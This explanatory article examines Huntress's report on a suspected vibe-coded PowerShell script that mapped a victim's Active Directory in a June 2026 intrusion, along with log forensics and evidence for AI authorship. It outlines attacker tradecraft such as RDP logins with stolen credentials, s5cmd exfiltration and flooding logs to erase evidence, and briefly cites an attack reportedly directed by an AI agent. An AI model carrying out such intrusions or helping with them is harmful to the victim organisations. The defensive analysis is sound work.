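# The vibe-coded script in an Active Directory intrusion reported by Huntress in July 2026

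## What Huntress reported, and the background needed to follow it

On 8 July 2026 the American security company Huntress described a network intrusion that took place on 3 June 2026. The intruder had run a script that an AI model appears to have written. The script collected the names of users, computers and groups from the victim's Active Directory, the Microsoft service that keeps track of them on a Windows network, and saved the names to files. Huntress argued in *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration* that the intruder had obtained the script by "vibe coding", which means telling a large language model (LLM, the kind of AI model behind chatbots and coding assistants) in plain language what a program should do, then going back to it until the program works.

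The trade press covered the story at once, partly because of the title inside the script, "100% Working AD Information Gathering Script - FULLY FIXED". More importantly, Huntress had the text of a suspected AI-written tool from a real break-in, and warned that security products looking for known files would miss such tools. There was at least one earlier case. In April 2024, before anyone spoke of vibe coding, *Suspected AI-generated PowerShell scripts used in cyberattack* (MyBroadband, 2024) reported a campaign that used suspected AI-generated scripts against German organisations. Huntress itself wrote that AI "isn't changing the game" in the 2026 incident, and that the intruder otherwise followed a routine the company had seen for years.

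### Active Directory, and why intruders map it

The example used throughout is an invented architects' practice. It has forty staff with a laptop each, a file server called FILES1 that holds drawings, contracts and payroll, and another server called DC1. When the bookkeeper logs in each morning, DC1 checks her password. DC1 also records that she belongs to the group "Accounts", and FILES1 uses that record to give her access to the payroll folder, which the architects cannot open.

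Active Directory (AD) is the collection of such records. Microsoft's *Active Directory Domain Services Overview* defines a directory as a hierarchical structure that stores information about objects on the network, such as user accounts, computers, printers and shared storage. DC1 is a domain controller, which TechTarget's *What is Active Directory (AD)?* defines as a Windows server with Microsoft's directory service installed. A domain is the set of accounts and machines that one such directory governs. Larger organisations run several domain controllers, each with a complete copy of its domain's directory, so an intruder who wants to read the directory needs to find only one of them. Organisational units and trusts also come up in the Huntress case. An organisational unit is a container for sorting accounts and machines, for instance by branch office. A trust is a link that lets one domain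 accept accounts from another, as when the practice buys a smaller firm and joins the two networks.

Suppose someone steals the bookkeeper's password. The thief can now log in but has never seen the network, and does not know that FILES1 exists or which of the forty people has administrator rights. The thief can find out through enumeration, which means systematically listing what the network contains, such as its accounts, machines and shared folders. *Detecting and Mitigating Active Directory Compromises* (2024), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with five partner agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes enumeration as a common step after a break-in. Intruders sometimes come to understand the directory better than the organisation that owns it.

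Active Directory does little to prevent this, because Microsoft designed it so that ordinary users as well as administrators could look things up. According to the six agencies, one of its main weaknesses is that every user account has enough permission to find flaws in the directory and exploit them. An attacker at the practice could therefore do this from the bookkeeper's account.

How the intruder uses the map depends on their aim. A list of forty usernames allows password spraying, in which the intruder tries one likely password against every account. The group memberships identify the administrators, whose accounts give access to everything else. The list of computers includes FILES1, which may hold passwords as well as drawings, since the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners have observed intruders scanning shared folders for carelessly stored passwords. In the June case,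 the intruder seems to have wanted files. Huntress reported that tools for locating and copying data appeared soon after the script ran, and described no attempt to take over an administrator's account.

### PowerShell and Remote Desktop

The script was written for PowerShell, a command shell and scripting language that Microsoft includes with Windows. At the practice, the technician who looks after the computers might use it to create ten new accounts with one command instead of filling in ten forms. A PowerShell script is a text file of such commands. According to Microsoft, the language has built-in support for common data formats, including CSV, a plain-text format that spreadsheet programs can open, so turning a directory into spreadsheets takes no special skill or extra software.

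The same convenience attracts intruders, who find PowerShell already installed on the machines they enter. The NSA (2022), the US signals intelligence agency, noted that intruders have often abused it after gaining access, and that some defenders had responded by removing it. The agency recommended configuring and monitoring PowerShell instead, partly because it also helps defenders automate their work and reconstruct what happened after an attack.

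Script block logging records the text of PowerShell code as Windows runs it, under Event ID 4104. Huntress rebuilt the intruder's script from those log entries.

Remote Desktop Protocol (RDP) is the Windows service for controlling a computer's desktop over a network. Microsoft's *Remote Desktop Protocol* describes it as carrying the server's display to the user and the user's keystrokes and mouse movements back to the server. The practice's technician can use it to work on FILES1 from home. Anyone else with the technician's password can do the same if they can reach the server, for example through the office's virtual private network (VPN), the encrypted connection that lets staff in from outside. The intruder in June logged in over RDP with stolen credentials, and Huntress thought they had probably reached the network through a VPN. If so, the intruder did not need to exploit a software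 flaw.

### Vibe coding

Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist and co-founder of OpenAI, coined "vibe coding" in a social media post in February 2025. He had left OpenAI a year earlier, though retellings sometimes credit the company with the term, including Khushal's *Vibe-Coded Malware Is Here*, a forum summary of research by the security firm McAfee. Karpathy was describing harmless weekend projects in which he accepted whatever code the model proposed without reading it, and pasted error messages back into the chat without comment until they went away.

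The practice's technician might do the same with a dull chore, such as finding accounts that nobody has used for a year. They describe the task to a chatbot, copy the code it returns into a file and run it. PowerShell prints an error. The technician pastes the error into the chat, and the model returns a longer version with a workaround and a message saying the problem is fixed. The second version fails at a different point, and the third one runs.

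The technician only had to recognise a list of old accounts on the screen, not understand the code, so people who could not have written the program themselves can use this method. It also means that anything else the model put in, such as decorative output or a placeholder name, stays in the file unless someone reads the code and removes it. Huntress inferred from the title of the June script that the intruder had gone through this kind of loop.

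Vibe coding leaves a person, the operator, in charge of the attack. The operator moves the code from the chat to the victim's machine and decides when to run it. An agent framework is software that lets an LLM plan and run commands with little human input, which removes much of the operator's work. Huntress' *AI, Scripts, Operator* discusses a separate attack, involving the software company ConnectWise, in which Microsoft says an AI agent directed the attack. Huntress described the attacker in the June intrusion as working through interactive command prompts, and nothing in its account points to an agent.

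### Signatures and behaviour

Security products recognise attacks in two broad ways, and Huntress's advice to defenders depends on the difference. One is signature detection, which recognises a malicious file by a known hash or string. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, and changing a single character of the file produces a different hash. A string is a stretch of text, such as a function name, that appears in every copy of a tool. Both work well on tools that are widely shared. Huntress gives the example of SharpHound, a program that collects data from Active Directory, which security products identify as soon as it is saved to disk.

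Behavioural detection means recognising an attack by the actions taken on a system, whatever code performs them. If an intruder at the practice runs SharpHound on Monday and a new script written by a chatbot on Tuesday, a signature catches SharpHound but has nothing to match the new script against. On both days, though, the bookkeeper's account queries DC1 for every user, computer and group in the company, and the results are saved as new files on a server she has no reason to use. A rule that looks for this pattern can detect both intrusions. Paganini (2026), in *Attacker Used AI to Build Custom PowerShell Recon Malware*, likewise notes that the June script's sequence of queries, exports and compression does not depend on who or what wrote the code.

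The technician also requests long lists from DC1 now and then, so a behavioural rule that doesn't distinguish the technician from a thief will raise false alarms.

Two kinds of product do most of this monitoring. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) monitors individual machines, such as FILES1 or the bookkeeper's laptop. Security information and event management (SIEM) collects logs from many machines and makes them searchable in one place. With a SIEM, an analyst at the practice could see the remote login on one server next to the burst of queries reaching DC1.

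### Why a listing script counts as malware

The June script read the directory, wrote what it found to disk and packed the results into a single archive. It did not destroy or encrypt files, or spread from machine to machine, though readers may expect such behavior because Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Malware Caught in Active Directory Attack* and most other coverage used the word "malware" in their headlines. If the practice's technician ran the same file to take stock of the network, it would be an ordinary, if clumsy, administrative tool.

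The script counts as malware because an intruder ran it without permission, as a step towards stealing data. Better-known tools are ambiguous in the same way. Huntress lists BloodHound, a program that maps Active Directory, among the offensive tools that defenders have long learned to spot, but the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend it to organisations that want to understand their own directory. A headline about AI-generated malware can therefore refer to code with no destructive function, as it does here.

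### Huntress as a source

IT Security Guru's *Huntress Uncovers ‘Vibe-Coded’ Malware Used to Map Active Directory Environments* (2026) appeared on the same day as Huntress's report and names Jevon Ang and Dray Agha as the analysts who recovered the script. Infosecurity Magazine's article and SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) followed on 9 July, TechRadar's *Vibe coded threats shift again* on 13 July and Paganini's article on 14 July. All five retell Huntress's account without adding evidence about the intrusion, so they count as one source.

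Infosecurity Magazine's account also differs from Huntress's. The magazine reported that the attacker used two programs, s5cmd and SharpShares, to copy stolen data out of the victim's network. Huntress ties only s5cmd, a program for moving files to and from Amazon's cloud storage, to data theft, and describes SharpShares as a tool for finding shared folders. Huntress's original report is therefore the safer source to cite.

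Huntress also stands to gain if readers believe that AI is making older products obsolete. It sells managed EDR and managed SIEM, services in which its own staff watch a customer's systems. Huntress closes its report on the script by urging defenders to give up "rigid, signature-based thinking" and presents its SIEM as able to catch what signatures miss.

That interest is more of a reason to question Huntress's general claims than its specific findings. But Huntress wrote that AI had not changed the game, which a vendor trying to cause alarm is unlikely to have written. The six agencies, which have no product to promote, also support the core of its advice, listing Event ID 4104 among the records that organisations should collect centrally and analyse promptly. Outsiders can check what Huntress says about the code because it published the full script, but it has not released the logs they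 would need to check its statements about the login, the timing or the other tools.

### What is not public

Huntress left out several facts that a reader would need in order to judge how serious the intrusion was.

- **The victim.** Huntress gives no name, sector, country or size. Its account establishes only that the organisation ran a Windows domain and had a server that the intruder could reach over RDP.
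- **The intruder.** There is no name, group or stated motive. Huntress writes in general terms of "mediocre" and "unsophisticated" attackers who benefit from vibe coding. TechRadar took the noisiness of the script as a hint that this attacker was low-skilled, which is a guess about a person nobody has identified.
- **The AI model.** Huntress attributes the script to an LLM without saying which one, or which company provided it.
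- **The amount of data taken.** The use of s5cmd suggests exfiltration, but Huntress gives no volume and does not describe the files.
- **The outcome.** TechRadar wrote that the intruders were "spotted and kicked out". Huntress's report contains no such statement. It does not say when the intruder lost access, whether anyone demanded a ransom or what the incident cost the victim.

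## Reconstructing the intrusion and recovering the script

The intrusion had five steps. Huntress published their order and two rough intervals, but no clock times. The table separates what Huntress reports as findings from what it inferred or a reader would have to infer. Outsiders cannot check the logs, so "observed" means observed by Huntress.

| Step | Timing | Observed | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
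| Remote login | Start of the account | The intruder logged in to a Windows server over RDP with working credentials | The intruder reached the network through the VPN |
| Staging | Not given | The intruder placed tools in C:\ProgramData | Why the intruder chose that folder |
| Script | Within minutes of the login | The intruder ran Untitled1.ps1 | An AI wrote it, and it worked in the victim's network |
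| s5cmd | About half an hour later | The intruder deployed s5cmd.exe in the same folder | How much data left, and where it went |
| SharpShares | After s5cmd, interval not given | The intruder ran it with a filter that left out administrative shares | The intruder wanted more files to steal |

### The login and the staging folder

Huntress describes the server as domain-joined, meaning that it belonged to the victim's domain and relied on a domain controller to check passwords. FILES1 at the architects' practice is such a server. An intruder who reaches its desktop with the bookkeeper's password can query DC1 from there as the bookkeeper, without breaking into anything else. Huntress does not say whose account the intruder used or what rights it had. Its phrase "pre-compromised credentials" means only that the intruder already had the password on arrival. They could have bought it, guessed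 it or stolen it months earlier.

The route through the VPN is the least certain part of the account. Huntress writes only that "context suggested" it, without describing that context. IT Security Guru conveys this doubt with the word "apparently", but Infosecurity Magazine and Paganini mention only the RDP login, so their readers could conclude that the victim had left Remote Desktop open to the internet, a mistake that needs a different fix. At the practice, an investigator would check the VPN's records for a session under the bookkeeper's name shortly before the login on FILES1.

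Once on the server, the intruder put the script and s5cmd in C:\ProgramData, a standard Windows folder for data that programs share between users. Huntress calls the folder a common staging area, a place where intruders gather their tools before using them. Huntress does not say where the intruder put SharpShares.

### s5cmd and SharpShares

s5cmd, itself a legitimate tool, works with Amazon S3, a service that rents out storage space, in units known as buckets, to anyone with an account. A thief on FILES1 could use it to send the practice's drawings to a bucket of their own. The practice might well use Amazon's storage for its backups, in which case the transfer would go to a familiar company by a familiar route. Huntress says it has often seen intruders abuse s5cmd to steal data.

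The report does not describe the half hour before s5cmd appeared. The intruder may have spent it reading the script's output, browsing folders or doing something else. Huntress comes closest to saying that data left the network when it writes that the intruder moved on "after securing the initial payload from the compromised server", but it names no destination. An s5cmd upload command normally includes the name of the receiving bucket, so a record of command lines could identify the destination. Firewall records could show how much data was sent, but Huntress published neither kind of record.

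The same phrase indicates that the first stolen files came from the server the intruder had already logged in to. Copying them did not require a map of Active Directory, and Huntress's account does not show that the intruder used the script's results before the first transfer.

The intruder next ran SharpShares, an open-source tool, to search for shared folders. Windows automatically creates some shares for administrators on nearly every machine, such as a hidden one covering the whole main drive. Huntress reports that the intruder deliberately filtered out the common ones. On the practice's network, a search with that filter would return the folders that staff use, such as "Drawings" and "Payroll", without dozens of identical administrative entries. Huntress interpreted this as a search for more data that ordinary users could access. It does not report a second transfer, so it is unknown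 whether the intruder took anything from other machines.

### What PowerShell records

Huntress worked from copies of the server's PowerShell log entries that its SIEM had collected, and does not say whether the script file was still on the server. The log is in one respect better evidence than the file, because it holds the text that PowerShell received, while an intruder can edit or delete a file after running it.

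When script block logging is on, PowerShell records every script block it processes, even if another program runs the PowerShell engine without opening a PowerShell window. Microsoft's *PowerShell ♥ the Blue Team* (2015) defines a script block as the base level of executable code in PowerShell. It can be a single typed command, a function, or a whole script.

Malware authors often scramble their code to keep people from reading it on disk. Microsoft gives the example of a small script that hides its final command in an encoded string. Running it produces four log entries. The first three contain the decoding routine and the encoded text, and the fourth contains the hidden command in plain form, because PowerShell must decode a command before running it. By Huntress's account, the June script did not hide what it did, so it needed no decoding.

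Besides code, an entry can give an analyst the file path and the security identifier, which Windows uses to identify an account, according to psmths' public reference page *EventID 4104*. At the practice, a single entry could therefore connect the text of a script with its file name, the time and the bookkeeper's account.

Several things are missing from these entries, and an investigator who forgets this will read too much into them:

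- PowerShell logs the text of a block whether or not it reaches every line. If a script has five ways of finding a server and the first one succeeds, the other four are still in the log.
- The entries do not contain the script's results. A separate feature, transcription, records commands together with their output, but someone has to switch it on, and Huntress mentions no transcripts.
- By default PowerShell logs a block only the first time it is used, so one entry does not mean one run. Administrators can add start and stop events for every run, though Microsoft warns that these can produce an extremely high volume of entries.

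The log could also help show where the intruder debugged the script. On a machine with full logging, each version the intruder tried should leave its own entries, because each correction changes the text. Huntress describes only one version. The intruder may have fixed the errors somewhere else and arrived with a finished script, but Huntress does not say whether it looked for earlier attempts.

### Putting a long script back together

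When a script is too long for one log event, PowerShell splits it into parts and writes each part as a separate 4104 event. Each event includes the part's number, the total number of parts and a script block ID that all parts of the script share.

Suppose that an intruder at the practice runs a script of 40,000 characters, and that one event holds 15,000 (an invented figure, chosen for easy sums). PowerShell then writes two full parts and a third of 10,000 characters. The technician happens to run a short command on the same server at the same moment. An analyst who opens the log, with the newest entry on top, finds this:

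| Script block ID | Part | Text in the event |
|---|---|---|
| B7 | 3 of 3 | The end of the trust list, the report and the archive |
| B7 | 2 of 3 | The collection of computers, groups and organisational units |
| C1 | 1 of 1 | The technician's check of free disk space |
| B7 | 1 of 3 | The title, the search for DC1 and the collection of users |

Real IDs are much longer than "B7", but the procedure is the same. The analyst keeps only the events marked B7, which removes the technician's command, and sorts them by part number. There are three events, and each lists a total of three parts, so the script is complete. The analyst then joins the texts into the 40,000-character script without adding spaces or line breaks, because a cut can fall in the middle of a word.

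If the second event had disappeared, the analyst would know that 15,000 characters were missing and where they belonged. The remaining text would still show that the script looked for DC1, listed the users and packaged the results.

Much more of a script can be missing in real cases. *Reconstructing PowerShell scripts from multiple Windows event logs*, by Singh, published by the security company Sophos, works through a script that had lost the first 96 of its 121 parts because Windows discarded them as the log filled up. Singh's recovery tool compares the number of events found with the total stated in them, and labels the output as partial when they differ. Singh argues that even a fragment can help an investigation. Huntress says it "fully recreated" the June script, which implies that it had every part.

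### What Windows logs by default

Full script block logging is off by default. Microsoft's *about_Logging*, the reference page for the PowerShell version built into Windows, explains how to turn it on through Group Policy, which applies settings to many machines at once, or through the registry, where Windows stores a single machine's settings. The change affects only new PowerShell sessions. If the practice's technician enables logging at 10:00 after noticing something odd, activity in a PowerShell window that the intruder opened at 9:50 may still go unrecorded.

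PowerShell automatically logs a block that contains content malicious scripts often use, even if nobody has configured this logging on the machine. Microsoft added this fallback because, as it observed in 2015, most companies discover they need the logging too late. It calls the fallback "a record of last resort" and does not offer it as a substitute for full logging or antivirus software. Setting the logging policy to "Disabled" also switches off the fallback, which gives less protection than leaving the policy alone.

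Sources disagree about whether script block logging is on by default. Singh writes that Microsoft enabled it by default with PowerShell 5.0. Microsoft's pages contradict this, and so does Packt's *PowerShell execution tracking events*, an excerpt from a technical book, which describes the feature as off by default except for suspicious scripts. That exception may explain the confusion, since it leaves 4104 events on machines where nobody enabled the logging. The US Defense Department's security guide for Windows Server 2025, reproduced by STIG Viewer (2026), still lists script block logging as a setting to enable, partly for the extra detail it provides after malware has run.

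The default matters in the June case because a script that lists a directory consists largely of commands that administrators use every day, so it might not contain anything that triggers the fallback. Huntress doesn't say whether the victim had full logging on or whether the fallback caught the script. The level of the logged events would help to show which. According to psmths, Windows gives a block that it flagged as suspicious the level "Warning", while Microsoft lists "Verbose" as the ordinary level.

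### How recovery fails

Even with logging on, the evidence can be lost. The PowerShell log holds only 15 megabytes by default, according to Evotec's *Restoring recovering PowerShell scripts from event logs*, and once it is full, new entries replace the oldest. If scheduled jobs on FILES1 wrote three megabytes of script text a day, the log would hold only the last five days. If the practice noticed an intrusion after a week, the log entries from it would already have been overwritten.

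An intruder can also fill the log on purpose to push out the evidence. Microsoft therefore advises organisations to move events off the machine as soon as possible. The victim in June was sending events off the machine, so the entries reached Huntress's SIEM.

An investigator can miss existing evidence by looking in the wrong log. PowerShell 7, a newer edition that organisations install separately, writes its 4104 events to a different log, PowerShellCore. Microsoft's *about_Logging_Windows* says an administrator must register PowerShell 7 as an event source on each Windows machine before it can write to the event log. Huntress found the June script in the log of the older, built-in edition, so the intruder must have run it in that edition.

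The log may also be encrypted. Scripts sometimes contain passwords, and full logging copies these into the log, where an intruder could read them. Microsoft therefore recommends Protected Event Logging, which encrypts sensitive entries with a public key. Reading them requires the matching private key, which Microsoft advises keeping off the machines that produce the logs. An outside investigator who receives the practice's encrypted log without that key has the right events but cannot read the script.

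### What the recovered script does

The script begins by looking for the domain and its main domain controller. It has five methods and tries them in order until one works:

1. It asks DNS, the service that translates names into network addresses.
2. It runs nltest, a Windows tool for checking a machine's connection to its domain.
3. It uses the Active Directory module, Microsoft's add-on of directory commands for PowerShell.
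4. It reads environment variables, which are settings that Windows keeps for each session.
5. It falls back on a server name written into the script.

The victim's server belonged to the domain, so one of the first four methods would normally have succeeded. Paganini reasons that the script probably never used the fifth. Huntress treats the server name in the fifth method as a leftover from the model's example, which is relevant to who wrote the script.

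After locating the domain controller, the script requests users, computers, groups, organisational units and trusts in turn. Huntress describes the code as heavily structured and repetitive, with each request inside its own error-handling block, which normally lets a script continue when one request fails. If the practice had no trusts and the request for them produced an error, the intruder would still get the forty users. The script prints its progress on the screen in several colours as it runs.

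The script saves its results in a new folder at the top of the C drive, with a name that begins "AD_Reports" and ends with the date and time. Huntress lists nine data files. Eight are CSV files, covering users, computers, groups, organisational units, subnets, trusts, a simplified list of users, and a list of users with email addresses. The ninth is a text file of subnets taken from DNS. A subnet is a block of network addresses, often belonging to one office or floor, so the two subnet files would show an intruder how the network is divided. For the practice, the file of computers would include FILES1 and the file of groups would include "Accounts".

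The script then writes a web page, AD_Report.html, that summarises how well the collection went, and compresses the whole folder into a ZIP archive beside it. This output is outside C:\ProgramData, so an investigator who searched only the staging folder would find the tools but miss the collected data. Investigators can also use the date and time in the output folder's name to check when the script ran, independently of the PowerShell log.

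Huntress ran the script on a working domain in a laboratory and published pictures of the results, including an example of the report page. Huntress does not state how many accounts the script listed in the victim's network, or whether the archive was among the files taken from it.

### Errors in the secondary accounts

Infosecurity Magazine wrongly reports that SharpShares copied data, and it merges the transfer and the search for shared folders into one step. An investigator relying on this account might look for stolen data in the wrong program's traffic and would not learn which step came first. The order affects how much data the victim should presume stolen. If the intruder had searched first, the s5cmd transfer could have included files from anywhere on the network. In Huntress's account, the transfer came before the search and took data from one server, so any theft from the shares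 would have required a second transfer.

TechRadar says the script apparently did its job well, but Huntress published results only from its laboratory. TechRadar also says, without support, that defenders removed the intruders, which could lead readers to think that someone interrupted the search for shared folders.

Paganini dates the investigation to 3 June. Huntress gives that date for the incident and does not say when its analysts began work. An investigation on the same day would imply a fast response, for which there is no public evidence.

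Paganini also writes that Huntress's SIEM "caught the activity" and that the defenders still saw the attacker. IT Security Guru is more careful and attributes to Huntress the statement that its SIEM identified the activity. As evidence, Huntress published a picture of the SIEM identifying the intruder's methods, but did not give the time of any alert. The SIEM could have raised an alarm while the script was running, or an analyst could have found the matching events later, after the first files had gone. Huntress does not claim that the SIEM blocked any of the five steps.

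## Judging whether an AI wrote the script

The log preserved the text of the June script but no record of who or what wrote it. Huntress judged from the text alone that the script was "undeniably AI-generated". It cited five signs: the title, a server name that nobody had replaced, the five ways of finding a domain controller, the coloured output, and the report produced as an HTML web page.

Huntress mostly compares a chatbot with a person who writes the whole script. But the intruder may have copied someone else's script from a forum or blog, or pasted such a script into a chatbot and asked it for repairs, so that a person and a model each wrote part of it. A sign is strong evidence of AI authorship only if it is much rarer in copied human code than in a chatbot's output, and some of Huntress's signs don't meet that standard.

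### The title

Huntress calls the script's title, "100% Working AD Information Gathering Script - FULLY FIXED", a classic artefact of prompting. It thinks the model added that label after its last fix. Chatbots often label fixes this way, and a person writing a private tool has little reason to.

Paganini also makes that last point, and adds that an AI puts such a label on the version that finally passed testing. But if the model wrote the title, it did so before the operator could run that version, so "100% working" was a prediction and isn't evidence that the script worked.

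People who share scripts have a reason to advertise them. Those offering cracked software or game cheats often describe it as "100% working", and forum posters write "fixed" when they replace a broken upload. An intruder who copied the script from such a thread would have copied the title too. The title is therefore good evidence that an earlier version failed, but weaker evidence about who repaired it. It still favours AI, because the human explanation requires an author who was publishing the script.

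### The server name

Huntress thinks the server name in the last of the five methods is an example that a model supplied and the intruder never replaced, and considers it the most glaring evidence that an AI wrote the script.

Human authors also use placeholder names in example code. Microsoft's documentation has used a fictional company called Contoso for decades, and anyone who copies a sample without reading it will copy that name too. The unedited name is strong evidence that the operator did not write that part of the script, or at least did not check it, but much weaker evidence that an AI wrote it.

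The name could also belong to a real server in another network where the operator or a previous owner of the script once used it. An investigator can check this. If the technician at the architects' practice found such a script on FILES1 with a fallback server at example.com, the name would be a placeholder, because that domain is reserved for documentation. If the server belonged to a dental clinic, someone should call the clinic, because the script may have been used there. Huntress does not describe checking whether the name in the June script matched a real network.

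### The five methods, the colours and the report

The script's five methods of finding a domain controller count modestly in favour of AI, because five is a lot for a script that ran on a server already joined to the domain. According to Huntress, a person would typically pick the best one or two, while a model told to make sure the search doesn't fail will produce every method it knows. If anyone gave a model such an instruction, nobody outside that conversation has seen it. Human authors also include fallbacks in scripts that have to run in many different networks, and shared scripts tend to grow as each user adds the method that works at their own site. An intruder who enters a new network every week would need fallbacks too.

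The coloured messages are weaker evidence of AI authorship. Huntress describes the cyan, green, red and yellow text as a common trait of a model trying to be helpful, though its analyst also admits to liking pretty output. PowerShell's ordinary command for printing a message has a colour option, and administrators routinely print successes in green and failures in red.

Huntress wondered why a thief would need a "beautiful HTML report" and thought the model had probably added one unasked. The report does little to show whether a person or an AI wrote the script. Administrators have a use for such reports, because managers and auditors want something they can open in a browser. People were writing directory scripts with HTML reports long before chatbots existed, and PowerShell has a built-in command for turning results into a web page. An intruder who copied one of those scripts would also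 have copied the code that produces the report.

In a 2023 intrusion described by the security firm Kroll, the intruders listed computers and user accounts with single-line PowerShell commands and saved the output as plain text files, which they later used when running their ransomware. The June script looks more polished than such work requires, as if it were made for an audience. But Kroll also found that the same intruders had a modified version of an open-source PowerShell script for scanning networks. Since intruders were already adapting other people's finished tools, polish alone does not suggest that a chatbot wrote the June script.

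### Comments, and the 2024 case

Huntress mentions another hallmark, "left-behind comments", in its closing paragraph but doesn't analyse any. The computer ignores comments, which are notes in the code for human readers.

Researchers suspected that an LLM had written a PowerShell script that the group TA547 used against German organisations in April 2024. According to TechRadar's *This new PowerShell malware looks like it was written by AI*, each component of the script had a grammatically correct and very specific comment above it, which the researchers regarded as typical of LLM-written code. They also said that whether an LLM wrote the script made no difference to defence.

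People also write tidy comments. Huntress' *The Commented Kill Chain* describes an attacker's script for disabling Microsoft's Defender antivirus, in which each comment describes the next step. Huntress credited this layout to the script's "original author" and treated the script as part of an old ransomware routine. An investigator who applied the TA547 reasoning to it might have called it AI-generated.

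Style is more informative when investigators can compare a script with earlier work by the same people. If a group has written terse, uncommented scripts for years and then produces one with a full-sentence comment above every block, its way of working has changed. Investigators can look for such a change in a known group like TA547. Nobody has identified the June intruder, so there are no earlier scripts to compare with this one.

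### The file name

The intruder saved the script as Untitled1.ps1, a name that probably comes from an editor. Paganini instead attributes the name to the intruder pasting code from a chatbot without naming the file, and the intruder may well have pasted the code.

PowerShell ISE, a Windows program for writing and running scripts, opens with one untitled tab, according to TechTarget's *Best practices for using PowerShell ISE for scripting*. Microsoft's *How to Write and Run Scripts in the Windows PowerShell ISE* says a new file is a .ps1 script by default, and an example on Petri, a site for Windows administrators, shows an unsaved file named Untitled2.ps1. The editor's name for the first tab would then be Untitled1.ps1. Pressing save would give a script that name whether someone typed it there or copied it from a blog or a chatbot. The name is therefore evidence of haste, but almost no evidence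 that an AI wrote the script.

Microsoft still ships the ISE with Windows, and it works only with the older edition of PowerShell. Huntress found the script in that edition's log, so the intruder could have pasted the code into the ISE on the victim's server. But on a server without PowerShell 7, most scripts would leave entries in the same log.

An investigator who has the original file can test the idea further. According to Microsoft's guide, the ISE saves new scripts by default as big-endian Unicode, a text encoding that few other editors use by default. The file's first bytes would show whether it has that encoding. The 4104 entries hold the script's text, not the file's bytes, so a script rebuilt from the log would not show how the original file was encoded.

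### Adding the signs together

Bayes' rule can combine several weak signs that an AI wrote a script. It multiplies the odds before seeing the evidence by a likelihood ratio for each sign. A likelihood ratio is the share of AI-written scripts that show the sign, divided by the share of human-written scripts that show it. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

No one has measured these ratios for directory scripts, so every figure in this example is illustrative. The example starts with even odds, assuming AI and human authorship are equally likely.

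| Sign | Five signs counted separately | Style signs counted once | Sceptical reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Server name | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Five methods | 2 | 2 for all three style signs | 1.5 for all three style signs |
| Coloured output | 1.5 | Included above | Included above |
| HTML report | 1.2 | Included above | Included above |
| Odds that an AI wrote it | 72 to 1 | 40 to 1 | 6 to 1 |
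| Probability | 98.6% | 97.6% | 86% |

The figures in the left-hand column multiply to 72 (5 × 4 × 2 × 1.5 × 1.2). Odds of 72 to 1 are a probability of 72/73, or 98.6%.

That multiplication is valid only if the signs are independent, meaning that among scripts by the same kind of author, finding one sign does not make another more likely. The style signs are not independent, because someone who bothers to colour the output is also more likely to add a report.

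In a hypothetical set of 100 AI-written scripts and 100 human-written ones, coloured output appears in 60 of the AI scripts and 40 of the human ones, a ratio of 1.5. An HTML report appears in 60 of the AI scripts and 50 of the human ones, a ratio of 1.2. Multiplying the two ratios gives 1.8. But if every script with coloured output also has a report, both signs appear together in 60 AI scripts and 40 human ones, so the true ratio for the pair is still 1.5. Once the investigator has seen the colours, the report adds no evidence, and multiplying by 1.2 counts the same fact twice.

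The middle column therefore counts the five methods, the colours and the report as one sign of thoroughness, with a ratio of 2. The result falls only from 98.6% to 97.6%, because the title and the server name provide most of the evidence.

A sceptic should therefore question the server name and the title. The strength of an unedited server name as evidence depends on how the human alternative would have produced the script. Suppose such a name appears in 40 of 100 AI-written scripts, 2 of 100 that intruders write themselves and 18 of 100 that they copy from other people. If writing and copying are equally common, the average for human scripts is 10 in 100, so the name is 4 times as likely in an AI-written script. If nearly all intruders copy, that ratio falls to about 2. The title also becomes weaker evidence, because a copied script is more likely to carry an advertisement. With ratios of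 2 for both the name and the title, and 1.5 for the style signs, the odds that an AI wrote the script are 6 to 1, or 86%.

The starting odds also matter. An investigator who thought that models wrote only one in five new attack scripts would start at 1 to 4, and the sceptical ratios would raise the probability to 60%. One who thought they wrote three in four would start at 3 to 1 and end at 95%. The second starting point is easier to defend in 2026 than it was at the time of the TA547 case, because many more people now write code by prompting. AI authorship is more likely than not under all these assumptions, but how much more likely depends heavily on figures that nobody has.

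### How sure the published accounts are

Huntress's word "undeniably" leaves no room for any of this, though the company is more careful about individual signs. It writes that the title "strongly implies" a conversation with a model and that the report is "likely" the model's addition. Infosecurity Magazine stated AI authorship as fact in its opening sentence, while The Hacker News, a security news site, used "suspected" in its headline. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, considered the evidence circumstantial but cumulative.

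The Alliance's description fits best, provided that "cumulative" does not mean treating signs with a common cause as independent evidence. Huntress used milder wording in its later post on the ConnectWise attack, calling its data "consistent with" Microsoft's view that an AI agent was responsible.

Huntress also states that the June script "has never existed before", but does not describe a search for earlier copies. If the claim is right, the intruder did not copy the script whole from a forum, and the strongest explanation for human authorship becomes much less likely. The full text is public, so anyone can search code-sharing sites and forum archives for its more distinctive lines. A match older than the chatbots would show that AI did not write that part of the script. Finding no match would be weaker evidence that AI did, because a lot of criminal code circulates in private channels.

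An incident report at the practice could say that an AI model probably wrote the script, that this judgement rests on the script's content and style, and that no record of a prompt or conversation has been found. It should also allow for mixed authorship, since the words "FULLY FIXED" fit a chatbot that repaired somebody else's script just as well as one that wrote its own.

### Software that detects AI-written code

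Instead of relying on this argument, an investigator could try a program that classifies code as human or AI-generated. Researchers have built many such programs, and their published scores range from nearly perfect to worse than guessing.

Most of the studies report an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. For AI-written code, it combines the share of flagged samples that are AI-written with the share of AI-written samples that the detector flags. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for each category, so a detector can't score well by identifying only the most common category correctly.

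*Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026), an entry in a research competition, is at the top of the range. Its detector, a retrained version of the language model Qwen3-32B, made 601 mistakes on 100,000 samples in Python, C++ and Java, for a macro-F1 of 0.994, though those samples resembled the ones it had learned from. The errors give some support to Huntress's belief in a recognisable chatbot style. Code from "base" models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, was often harder to detect. For one IBM model, the error rate was 4.11% on code from the base version and 2.60% on code from the instruction-trained version. The paper suggests that this training may make a model's code more like a template.

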